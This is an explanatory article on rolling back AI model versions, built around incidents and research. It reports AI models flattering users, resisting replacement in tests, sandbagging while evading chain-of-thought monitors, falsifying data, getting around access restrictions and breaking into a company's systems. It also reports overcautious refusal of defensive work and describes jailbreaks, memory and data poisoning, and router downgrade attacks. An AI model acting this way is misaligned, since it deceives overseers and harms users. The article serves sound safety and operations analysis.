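You can't always tell from a model's name whether it is an alias. Before Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for a snapshot with a date in its name. `claude-sonnet-4-6` has the same format but is itself a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that names like this point to the latest model. From the 4.6 generation onwards, Anthropic releases any updated model under a new name.

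Naming a specific snapshot, which developers call pinning, lets a deployer choose when to change models and test the new one first. It also makes a rollback simple, because the deployer only has to put the old name back. Someone who used `chat-latest` and preferred October's model to November's could not go back unless OpenAI also offered October's model under its own name.

*Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the company's 2023 explanation for letting deployers delay a move to a new model version. Most of OpenAI's measurements improve with a new version, but performance on some tasks may get worse, so a deployer whose product depends on one of those tasks has a good reason to wait.

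Pinning a model version keeps its name and weights the same, but Anthropic warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the code that chooses each token) can still change. If a pinned model starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers such a change the most likely cause.

The other risk of pinning is that a team may stop testing newer models, and then have to switch in a hurry when the provider retires the pinned one.

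### How rollback differs from other repairs

A patch repairs the new version and keeps it in service. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding pictures. The models kept their names after the fix. A rollback would have taken away everything else the new models offered.

Withdrawing a model, as Anthropic did when it suspended access to Fable 5 in June 2026, does not necessarily restore an earlier one. A company can also withhold a model from release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. That model had shown high levels of deception, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

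The main advantage of a rollback is that the company can do it without first understanding the fault. The earlier version has already served real users, whereas a patch is new and might have faults of its own. Companies often do both, using a quick patch to limit the harm while they prepare the rollback.

### The steps of a rollback

Before releasing a new version, a developer has to make sure the old one can still be run. Suppose the coding assistant's developer moves from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that Opus 4.7 rejects requests that set `temperature`, which controls how random the answers are, to anything but its default value, so the developer deletes the setting. If the developer later returns to Opus 4.6 without restoring it, the old model will run with a different amount of randomness than before. If the developer has also adopted the API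 version of October 21, 2026, which removed the setting for every model, restoring it requires undoing that upgrade too.

A provider has to keep enough computers available to run the old model. If it switches them all to the new model on release day, it will need time to switch them back.

If the log includes the model version, an engineer can detect a problem by comparing complaints, errors and refusals before and after a change. When several parts change on the same day, the engineer can't tell from the log which one caused the problem.

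Someone needs the authority to order a rollback at any time, including weekends. That person has to weigh the harm from the fault against the release's improvements, since a rollback removes both. Agreeing on limits in advance helps, because after a launch the people who built the new version may be reluctant to conclude that it has failed. For example, the team might agree to roll back if complaints stay at twice their usual level for two hours.

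A deployer with a pinned model can shift traffic to an earlier version in minutes by changing the model name. A provider with hundreds of millions of users will probably move them in stages, because the old version's servers could fail if everyone switched at once.

When a company rolls back a model, some users will be in the middle of a conversation. If the company moves them to the earlier version at once, that version will read the faulty answers as part of the conversation and may continue in the same way. If it lets them finish on the new version, the fault lasts longer. Starting a fresh conversation avoids both problems, but the user loses the context. The company also has to check anything saved from the faulty version, such as cached answers or notes in a memory feature.

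A rollback makes the next request in a long conversation more expensive, because the earlier model can't use the later model's cache. The cache stores the computation a model has already done on a conversation, which lowers the price of the next request. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million tokens to read from GPT-6.1 Sol's cache and $2.50 to write to it. If a deployer rolled back from GPT-6.2 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol with 10,000 open sessions of 200,000 tokens each, the input for the first request in each session would cost about 50 cents instead of 2 cents, or $5,000 in total instead of $200.

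After a rollback, the metric that revealed the problem should return to its earlier level. If complaints fall by half and then level off, some traffic may still be reaching the new version, or there may be a second cause. A different metric can't confirm that the rollback worked, because it may never have been affected by the problem.

### Canary releases

A canary release limits the damage from a bad version by sending it only a small share of traffic at first. If it performs worse than the old version, most users will never have used it, and the old version will still be running.

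The difficulty is how many requests the comparison needs. Let *p*₁ be the old version's refusal rate and *p*₂ the new version's. The number of requests needed for each version is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so comparing two identical versions would produce a false alarm 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test would detect a real rise of this size 80% of the time.

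To detect a rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 3%, the company needs about 3,800 requests per version. To detect a rise from 0.02% to 0.03%, it needs about 392,000. Refusals increase by half in both cases, but at the lower rates, 3,800 requests would produce about one refusal from each version. Rates this low are realistic for classifiers like Anthropic's, whose rate is about 0.05%.

These figures assume groups of equal size. If the canary gets 5% of traffic, the old version handles 19 times as many requests, so its rate is known more precisely and the canary needs only about 2,400 or 244,000 requests.

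| Total requests per day | Time to detect 2% → 3% | Time to detect 0.02% → 0.03% |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Half a day | Seven weeks |
| 10 million | 7 minutes | 12 hours |

A small deployer is unlikely to notice a change in a rare kind of refusal during a canary release. It would learn more from replaying a fixed set of prompts likely to trigger that refusal. A large provider could gather enough traffic to detect the change in minutes, but should still run the canary for at least a day because people ask different things at different times of day.

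The true numbers are larger because requests from the same person resemble one another. The company should assign each user to a single version, which also keeps the product from behaving differently partway through a conversation. It should also limit the number of metrics it tests. With 20 independent metrics at 5% significance, it can expect an average of one false alarm per release even if nothing has changed.

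### Weights: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

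The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, a comparison much like a canary release, seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release tests did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch the update based on the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

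A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the model's training signals, and it believes this helped make the model too agreeable. Its A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of votes. A flattering model may well score better on such a test, so more data would only have made OpenAI more confident, wrongly, that the new model was better.

By Sunday, April 27, user feedback, early usage and OpenAI's internal signals from the two days after the launch had made it clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began returning all traffic to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

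OpenAI could roll back before it knew the cause because restoring the old weights removed all the changes in the update. In its first statement, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer statement on May 2, it described several changes, including some involving memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. OpenAI promised afterwards to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B test looks good.

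### Settings and prompts: Claude Code in March and April 2026

In early March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which changed the model's weights.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
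| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| Prompt instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

In the first change, Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen, and in Anthropic's tests medium effort was only slightly less capable. Users disagreed with the change, so Anthropic first tried making the setting more visible. Most people still kept the default, so Anthropic restored it to high.

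The second change was meant to save money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The software should have deleted the model's earlier reasoning once, but it did so on every later turn, so Claude carried on working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic repaired the bug, and that repair counts as a patch, not a rollback. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce.

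The third change added a prompt instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction for weeks without seeing any harm. When it later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop caused by the instruction. Anthropic had added the line because Opus 4.7 was wordy, but the drop was the same for Opus 4.6. A user who had gone back to the older model to avoid the problem would still have had the faulty prompt.

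Anthropic learned of the problems from user reports, which it began investigating in early March. At first it couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and its internal use and evaluations didn't reproduce the problems. The first two changes overlapped for twelve days and affected different users, which made the decline look general and inconsistent. A drop of this size is also hard to measure. If an evaluation's pass rate fell from 80% to 77%, confirming the drop with the formula above would take about 2,900 tasks per version, or fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks.

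Anthropic now plans to gradually roll out any change that might make the model less capable, with "soak periods" in which the change runs for a while before more people get it. It also promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately.

### Serving software: Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025

Claude Opus 4.1 gave some users worse answers for 56.5 hours between August 25 and 28, 2025. Anthropic's notice, quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, attributed this to a rollout of its inference stack (the serving software). Anthropic rolled the software back for Opus 4.1, then found the same fault in Opus 4 and began a rollback there too. Pinning Opus 4.1 did not protect developers, because the fault was in the serving software and not in the model's weights.

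Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September, describes a larger failure. A misconfiguration in Opus 4.1 occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as a Thai word in an English answer or an obvious syntax error in a program. The postmortem dates the rollback to September 2, although Opus 4.1 had recovered by August 28. September 2 is probably when Sonnet 4, the last affected model, recovered.

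Meanwhile, a routing error had been sending some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers since August 5. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on August 29 increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Some users were affected much more than others, because once a conversation reached a wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. Anthropic corrected the routing and didn't need a rollback.

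The third fault appeared when engineers removed an old workaround they thought was no longer necessary. The workaround had masked a deeper bug that sometimes discarded the most probable next token. Anthropic rolled back the new code for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12. It also rolled back the code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, but it had been unable to reproduce the bug there and so had no clear way to confirm that the rollback had fixed anything. It then switched to a slower but exact method of finding the most probable tokens.

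Here too, users reported the problem, and their reports helped Anthropic isolate the bugs, according to its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025). The first complaints came in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late that month, when they had become more frequent and persistent. It had used canary groups, but its evaluations didn't capture the problem, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations.

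Averages can hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose users normally complain about 2% of answers, and a bug raises that rate to 50% for 0.8% of requests. The overall complaint rate rises only to about 2.4%, and detecting the increase would take about 23,000 requests per version.

### Surrounding code: Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it began posting antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to code that feeds into Grok, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, had unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions.

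xAI tested the instructions by removing them in turn and blamed three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others, which Willison (2025) also reproduces, told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. Together, according to xAI, they made Grok repeat and reinforce whatever extremist views were already in the thread.

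The update ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot on X. xAI then removed the old code, which amounts to rolling back the update, but it also restructured the whole system, so Grok didn't return to its July 6 state. The open-session problem was unusually serious here because Grok's offensive replies stayed in public threads that it might read again.

xAI's statement says only that it "observed undesired responses" on the morning of July 8. It doesn't specify whether a monitor, an employee or the public noticed them first, though by then anyone on X could see them. The diagnosis also comes from xAI alone. Musk had promoted a significant improvement to Grok a few days earlier, and on July 9 he said that it had been "too compliant to user prompts". Outsiders can't rule out that the earlier update contributed.

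It was also the second such incident in two months. In May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt and that the behaviour stopped within a few hours. xAI promised that nobody would be able to change the prompt without review. In July, US lawmakers wrote to xAI to ask what had come of this promise (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

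### Whether an attack has ever set off a rollback

The known published rollbacks began when people noticed bad answers. None began with a refusal-rate alert or with detecting that users were attacking the model. The more glaring the bad answers were, the sooner the company acted. Grok's update stayed live for 16 hours and GPT-4o's for about five days, while the lower reasoning effort in Claude Code, which made answers only somewhat worse, stayed live for 34 days.

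The May incident with Grok is the closest to an attack, but somebody with access to the prompt caused it, and people noticed it because of Grok's strange public answers. The closest example of a refusal alert is an OpenAI incident on July 29, 2026, listed in Pingoru's *Elevated error rates with the invalid_prompt error code* (2026). OpenAI's API has used this code for prompts that its policy checks reject, among other things. OpenAI applied an unspecified "mitigation" within 45 minutes, and the incident log doesn't mention an attack or a rollback.

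When users have misused a model on a large scale, companies have chosen remedies other than a rollback. In January 2026, people used Grok's image tool to make sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, and xAI limited the tool to paying users. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert, Ajder, who called this "a blunt instrument" because anyone could buy a month's subscription. The article does not mention a return to an earlier version. Anthropic likewise responded to the Fable 5 bypass with a new classifier.

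Attacks may have led to rollbacks that were never made public, since companies publish few of their incidents and have a reason not to disclose one that would show attackers what had worked. But refusal-rate alerts would probably not have helped in the four cases above. Flattery, forgetfulness in a coding agent and a stray Thai word needn't change how often a system refuses, and Grok's problem was partly that it refused too little.

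### Retirement and preservation

A rollback is possible only while the old version is available. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail with a 404 error. It retired Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2026, exactly a year after the date in the snapshot's name. It will retire Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, so a deployer who has just moved from that model to Opus 5.5 has until then to go back. Amazon Bedrock and some other cloud platforms set their own retirement dates.

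In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three for specialized variants, but previews may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten these periods for safety or legal reasons. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 lasted more than three years, until October 2026, while the first GPT-5 snapshot, from August 2025, will shut down after 16 months, on December 11, 2026. Some customers may be able to keep a model longer by paying for dedicated capacity.

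Providers retire models mainly because of the cost of serving them. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* explains that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number. Storing the weights without running them is far cheaper. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists.

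Anthropic made this promise for reasons other than quick rollback. Some users value a particular model, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In tests with fictional scenarios, some Claude models also behaved badly to avoid replacement when they had no other way to object, and Anthropic hopes that gentler retirement will reduce this risk. It also thinks models might have interests of their own, though it considers this speculative. It now interviews each model before retirement and keeps the record with the weights.

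So far, one retired model, Claude Opus 3, has stayed in wider use. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* announced that it would remain available to paying users of Anthropic's app and, on request, through the API. Anthropic hasn't promised this for other models.

A company can eventually bring back an old model from stored weights, but to roll back within hours it needs a version that it has kept ready to run. To restore a stored model, staff would have to find free computers, load the model and make it work with serving software that may have had years of changes since the model last ran. They would also need classifiers for it, and activation probes trained on a newer model wouldn't work on the old one.

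## Whether an earlier version is safer

Keeping an old version ready to run helps against an attack only if the old version is actually safer. The argument for rollback as a defence has four premises:

1. The weakness came with the new version.
2. The old version lacks it.
3. The old version has no worse weakness of its own.
4. The attack has left nothing behind outside the version.

If all four premises are true, going back removes the weakness and exposes users to nothing worse. The first two premises differ because a company that restores only the model will keep a weakness that arrived with a new tool or prompt. The first premise is easy to mistake for true because people test a new model hard in its first weeks, and may then find a weakness that earlier versions have had for years.

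### Two senses of "safer"

Older models are often safer because they are less capable of helping an attacker, but they are also often worse at refusing harmful requests and behaving well.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is an example. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It is the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" in cybersecurity. Yet it refused far more of OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks than Sol did. The table adds results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

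| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities | Lower | Higher | Sol |
| Cybersecurity jailbreaks refused | 59% | 91.5% | Astra |
| Prompt injections that succeeded, with 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | Astra |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% | Astra |
| Harmful outcomes in simulated office work, default setup | 8.0% | 3.0% | Astra |
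| Misbehaviour visible in the written reasoning | More | Less | Sol |

The last row concerns the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. OpenAI's monitors check this text for signs of misbehaviour, and the company reports a "substantial decrease" in how much Astra's chain of thought reveals. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. Sol is therefore easier to monitor if a company suspects the model itself of misbehaving.

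Some of these tests probably overstate how safe Astra is compared with earlier models. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreaks to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to score badly. Astra also mentions more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, it did so in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, and the gap remained when OpenAI left out the tasks where the reasoning mentioned a possible test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one task and Sol in 36%. But Apollo did not treat Astra's low rates as substantial evidence of good behaviour, because Astra so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

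Which sense of "safer" matters more depends on the attacker. The expected harm from a harmful request is the probability that it succeeds multiplied by the harm the answer then causes. By OpenAI's figures, such requests succeed 41% of the time with Sol and 8.5% of the time with Astra, so returning to Sol would reduce expected harm only if its answers did less than about a fifth as much harm as Astra's.

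That changes if the attacker keeps trying. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.5% with Sol and 59% with Astra, so Sol would be safer if its answers did less than about three fifths as much damage as Astra's. After fifty attempts, both models have almost certainly complied at least once, and only their capability matters. Real attempts aren't independent, and classifiers would stop some of them. But a newer model that refuses more seems safer against casual misuse, while a less capable model may be safer against a patient, skilled attacker.

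### How the same attacks fare on successive versions

Most safety studies test models at a single point in time, as *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* points out, and the few that compare versions have conflicting results. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, especially within the same family. *PandaGuard* (2025) found no consistent improvement over time, and some Qwen3 models did worse than Qwen2.5 ones. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) reports that Liu and colleagues also found that updates to GPT, Llama and Qwen don't reliably make them harder to attack.

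Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used the same automated search to attack four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models. The share of attacks that produced harmful answers was 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. By this measure, rolling back from Gemma 3 to Gemma 2 would have reduced the share of successful attacks, but rolling back from Gemma 4 to Gemma 3 would have nearly tripled it.

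Mitra also replayed the attacks developed against each generation on the other three, and only 1.4% to 7.9% produced harmful answers. So a rollback might well defeat most of the prompts attackers use today and appear to have worked. But on Gemma 3, attackers who started a new search would soon succeed a third of the time, so the second premise can be true even if the third is false.

These figures are rough. Mitra ran the search only three times per model, the models grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters, and a larger judge model confirmed only 74% of the harmful labels it checked. *REPRO* (2026) reports the opposite impression, that attacks on earlier versions of Grok often work on later ones, but didn't measure this systematically. The two may disagree partly over what counts as success, since 14% to 52% of Mitra's replayed attacks avoided a refusal but usually didn't get anything harmful.

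In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) made 15,652 matched attempts on each of three versions of Anthropic's models.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded, all subjects | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Child safety | 10.78% | 5.15% | 5.02% |
| Attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

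The newest model did worst overall, but the oldest did worst on cybersecurity and child safety. Some of Fable 5's advantage comes from answering less often. Among the attempts that each model answered, automated search succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%). Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the apparent decline. The order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also reverses under a more lenient standard of success.

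Anthropic's fallback system sends Fable 5's flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, which complied far more often in these tests. That choice is reasonable only under the first meaning of "safer", because Opus 4.8 is easier to persuade but less able to help the person who persuades it.

### A jailbreak that works on both versions

Rolling back doesn't help if the old version has the same weakness, and it does harm if the old version is easier to jailbreak in other ways. A company can check for the same weakness with little effort by replaying the attack on the old version before moving any users to it. The replay should include variations of the attack, because a slight rewording may work even if the original prompt fails.

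The company needs a remedy outside the model's weights, such as a classifier trained on the attack, and it should search its logs for accounts that have already used the attack. If the danger comes from one of the new model's capabilities, the company can limit that capability to approved users.

### A weakness that an update introduced

Rollback is most effective when the earlier version is safer. It worked for GPT-4o's flattery, although no attacker was involved. Rolling Fable 5.1 back to Fable 5 might help only partly. A single persuasive rewording succeeded in 7.63% of Franco's attempts on Fable 5.1, compared with 0.42% on Fable 5. But going back would also undo an improvement, since child-safety attacks using automated search succeeded 10.2% of the time against Fable 5 and 5.5% against Fable 5.1.

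A provider that rolls back for security also has to withdraw the faulty snapshot. If it only points an alias at the old version, ordinary customers move back, but attackers can still request the new one by name. After a patch, the provider likewise has to withdraw the unpatched version, because an attacker will choose whichever available version is weakest.

Restoring the old version gives the company time to find out what went wrong in training. If the company doesn't find the cause, the next update may have the same weakness.

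### Poisoned training data or feedback

Rollback can help against poisoning, but ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to reveal which version came before it. In one experiment by Hillel and colleagues, a tenth of the 2,000 training examples were false. The trained model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. The researchers inserted those examples directly, but their attack through votes also left benchmark scores roughly unchanged. They trained models of only 7 billion parameters, but larger models may not be much safer, because other research they cite found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

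If the company knows which falsehood to look for, it can find the first bad version by testing one from the middle of the model's history, then one from the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. With 16 versions, this takes four tests. The method doesn't work for poison with a secret trigger, because the company doesn't know what to test.

The company also has to remove the poisoned votes from its data, or the next round of training will teach the falsehood again. It should check the reward model too, which is a separate model that scores answers during training. *SAFER* (2025) flipped between 0.5% and 5% of the labels in a reward model's training data. Carefully chosen flips made the model much worse at scoring safety but largely preserved its scoring of ordinary chat, while random flips had little effect. If a company restored the chat model but kept a damaged reward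 model, it would train the fault into the next chat model.

Training can make a model less safe without anyone intending it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) shows a real conversation in which a user praises the model's jailbroken answers. A provider that trained on such praise would reward the model for giving in to jailbreaks.

### Poisoned memory and retrieved documents

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next. Suppose an email falsely states that the user wants every invoice copied to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might save the instruction as a preference and leak every invoice from then on. The fourth premise is then false, because the notes are stored outside the weights and any model that reads them gets the same instruction.

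*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems by planting one such instruction in each of a series of multi-session tasks. In 15% to 46% of the runs, depending on the system, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session. When the researchers refined the wording for each system, the range rose to 30% to 71%. They used GPT-5.6 Luna to refine the instructions, which still worked on three other models, two of them from other companies. The researchers ran each model from the start and didn't swap models after the poisoning, so this is fairly strong but indirect evidence that poison survives a rollback.

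The poison had less effect on agents that already had about 50 sessions of harmless history. With that history, one system never acted on the poison, but another still did at least once in 45% of runs.

*MemoryGraft* (2025) concludes that the effects of poisoned memory last until someone cleans or rebuilds the memory. Deleting the original poisoned note may not be enough, because an agent that acts on it often writes new notes about what it did. In Yang and colleagues' tests with the refined wording, at least some of the poison came from these later notes in 37% to 63% of the cases where it resurfaced.

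Cleaning poisoned memories is also unreliable. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could repair their own poisoned memories in 24 configurations. The agents removed the poison and kept all the legitimate memories in 56.1% of cases.

Rolling back the memory itself would be more dependable. *ChronoMem* (2026) proposes saving versions of an agent's memory so that someone can restore an earlier state. Restoring the whole memory removes the later copies along with the original, but also loses whatever the agent has legitimately learned since. The company also has to restore any search index built from the same notes. Restoring the memory doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending the invoices.

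Keeping the original conversations helps when rebuilding a model's notes. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) tried to repair notes that another model had written. Working from the notes alone, they never restored 90% of normal performance in 48 attempts. With the original history, they reached that level in 34 of 48 attempts when switching models in one direction. Their notes had lost information but contained nothing malicious. After an attack, the history would include the malicious email, and the company would have to remove it before rebuilding the notes.

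### Lost fixes and disrupted customers

A rollback may remove fixes that a deployer relies on. A deployer that gave its assistant access to email because Astra resists injected instructions, for example, would take a much larger risk with Sol.

Memory makes switching harder even without an attack. Goyal and Ray had two small models read each other's notes. One model was about 10 percentage points more accurate when it used the other's notes instead of its own, and the second was about 13 points less accurate. Facts stored in a fixed format transferred with almost no change. The models came from different families, so two versions of one model might differ less. A drop in accuracy doesn't cause a crash, so a deployer may not notice that its agent has become worse at recalling information.

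### Forced downgrades

If attackers know what makes a company roll back to an older version of a model, they can try to trigger a rollback. Web browsers had a similar problem in 2014, when the POODLE attack made them fall back to a 1996 encryption protocol that attackers could break.

Something similar can happen with a router, software that decides which model answers each request. *RerouteGuard* (2026) warns that an attacker may steer a harmful request to a weaker or unfiltered model that fails to refuse it. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2026) found a router that sent jailbreak attempts to weaker models without being steered, apparently treating them as easy questions. Agents can also downgrade themselves. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes attacks in which a security step fails and the agent finishes the task another way, without the protection.

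An attacker gains little by forcing a fallback to a model that anyone can already select, but gains more by forcing a rollback for everyone, because that can bring back a weakness in other people's assistants. Suppose a company has promised to roll back if complaints stay at twice their usual level for two hours. If it normally gets 200 complaints an hour, someone with a few hundred accounts could probably trigger a rollback. There seem to be no published cases of this, but the company could guard against it by giving more weight to complaints from long-standing accounts and having a person confirm the decision. It could also refuse to return to any version with a known serious weakness, much as some phones block the installation of old software.

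Some attackers want the newest model because they are trying to copy its abilities. MiniMax, for example, moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours. These attackers would lose something in a rollback.

### Open-weight models

A provider can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. In 2026, Mitra ran all four Gemma generations, two of them from 2024, on a rented or private machine without needing Google's servers. Switching to Gemma 4 made attacks less successful, but an attacker can keep using Gemma 3.

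People can also alter their copies. Franco's attacks came from Qwen models that someone had modified to stop them from refusing requests. The models ran on local machines, where no provider could monitor them. Rollback and patching protect only those who install the replacement, so the developer's main chance to prevent misuse is before release.

Open weights make rollback easier for honest deployers. A deployer that keeps the files can return to an old version years later, even if the developer has retired it. Defenders may also need a model that doesn't refuse them. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight the attack, but they refused, so it used an open Chinese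 model instead.

### Rolling back first or patching forward

The best argument for a quick rollback is that people are being harmed while the company still doesn't understand the problem. The old version has faults, but months of use have revealed many of them. The company can also undo the rollback if it turns out to be a mistake.

Let *h* be the harm that the weakness causes each day, *p* the probability that the old version lacks it, *g* the extra daily harm from losing the new version's fixes, *C* the one-off cost of switching, and *t* the number of days until a patch is ready. Rolling back first is better if

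*t*(*ph* − *g*) > *C*.

Suppose *h* = 100, *g* = 20 and *C* = 300, in any unit of harm. Rollback is then worthwhile if the patch will take more than 5 days when *p* = 0.8, or more than 30 days when *p* = 0.3. Replaying the attack on the old version may take only an hour and can greatly raise or lower *p*, so it should nearly always come first.

When the company suspects the model rather than its users, the case for rolling back is stronger with a model like Astra. If its written reasoning reveals less, engineers will probably take longer to find out what it is doing, which makes *t* larger.

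Patching the current version is better than rolling back when the company understands the weakness and can fix it within a day or two, or when the old version has weaknesses that attackers already know. Going back can make old jailbreaks work again. OpenAI retests its newer models against the jailbreaks it found in earlier rounds and has a team on call at all hours to respond to new ones. A rollback can discard some of this work, which a patch would build on.

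Rolling back to an earlier model would not have addressed the main cause of the Hugging Face attack. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model but kept Sol in service. According to the company's later tests, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, so the fault was largely in how it had set up its own testing. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, isolated its test systems more strictly and added monitoring.

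A company can sometimes restore a model's old weights and keep the newest classifiers in front of them. This retains some of the recent fixes, but the company would have to test the combination and retrain any activation probes.
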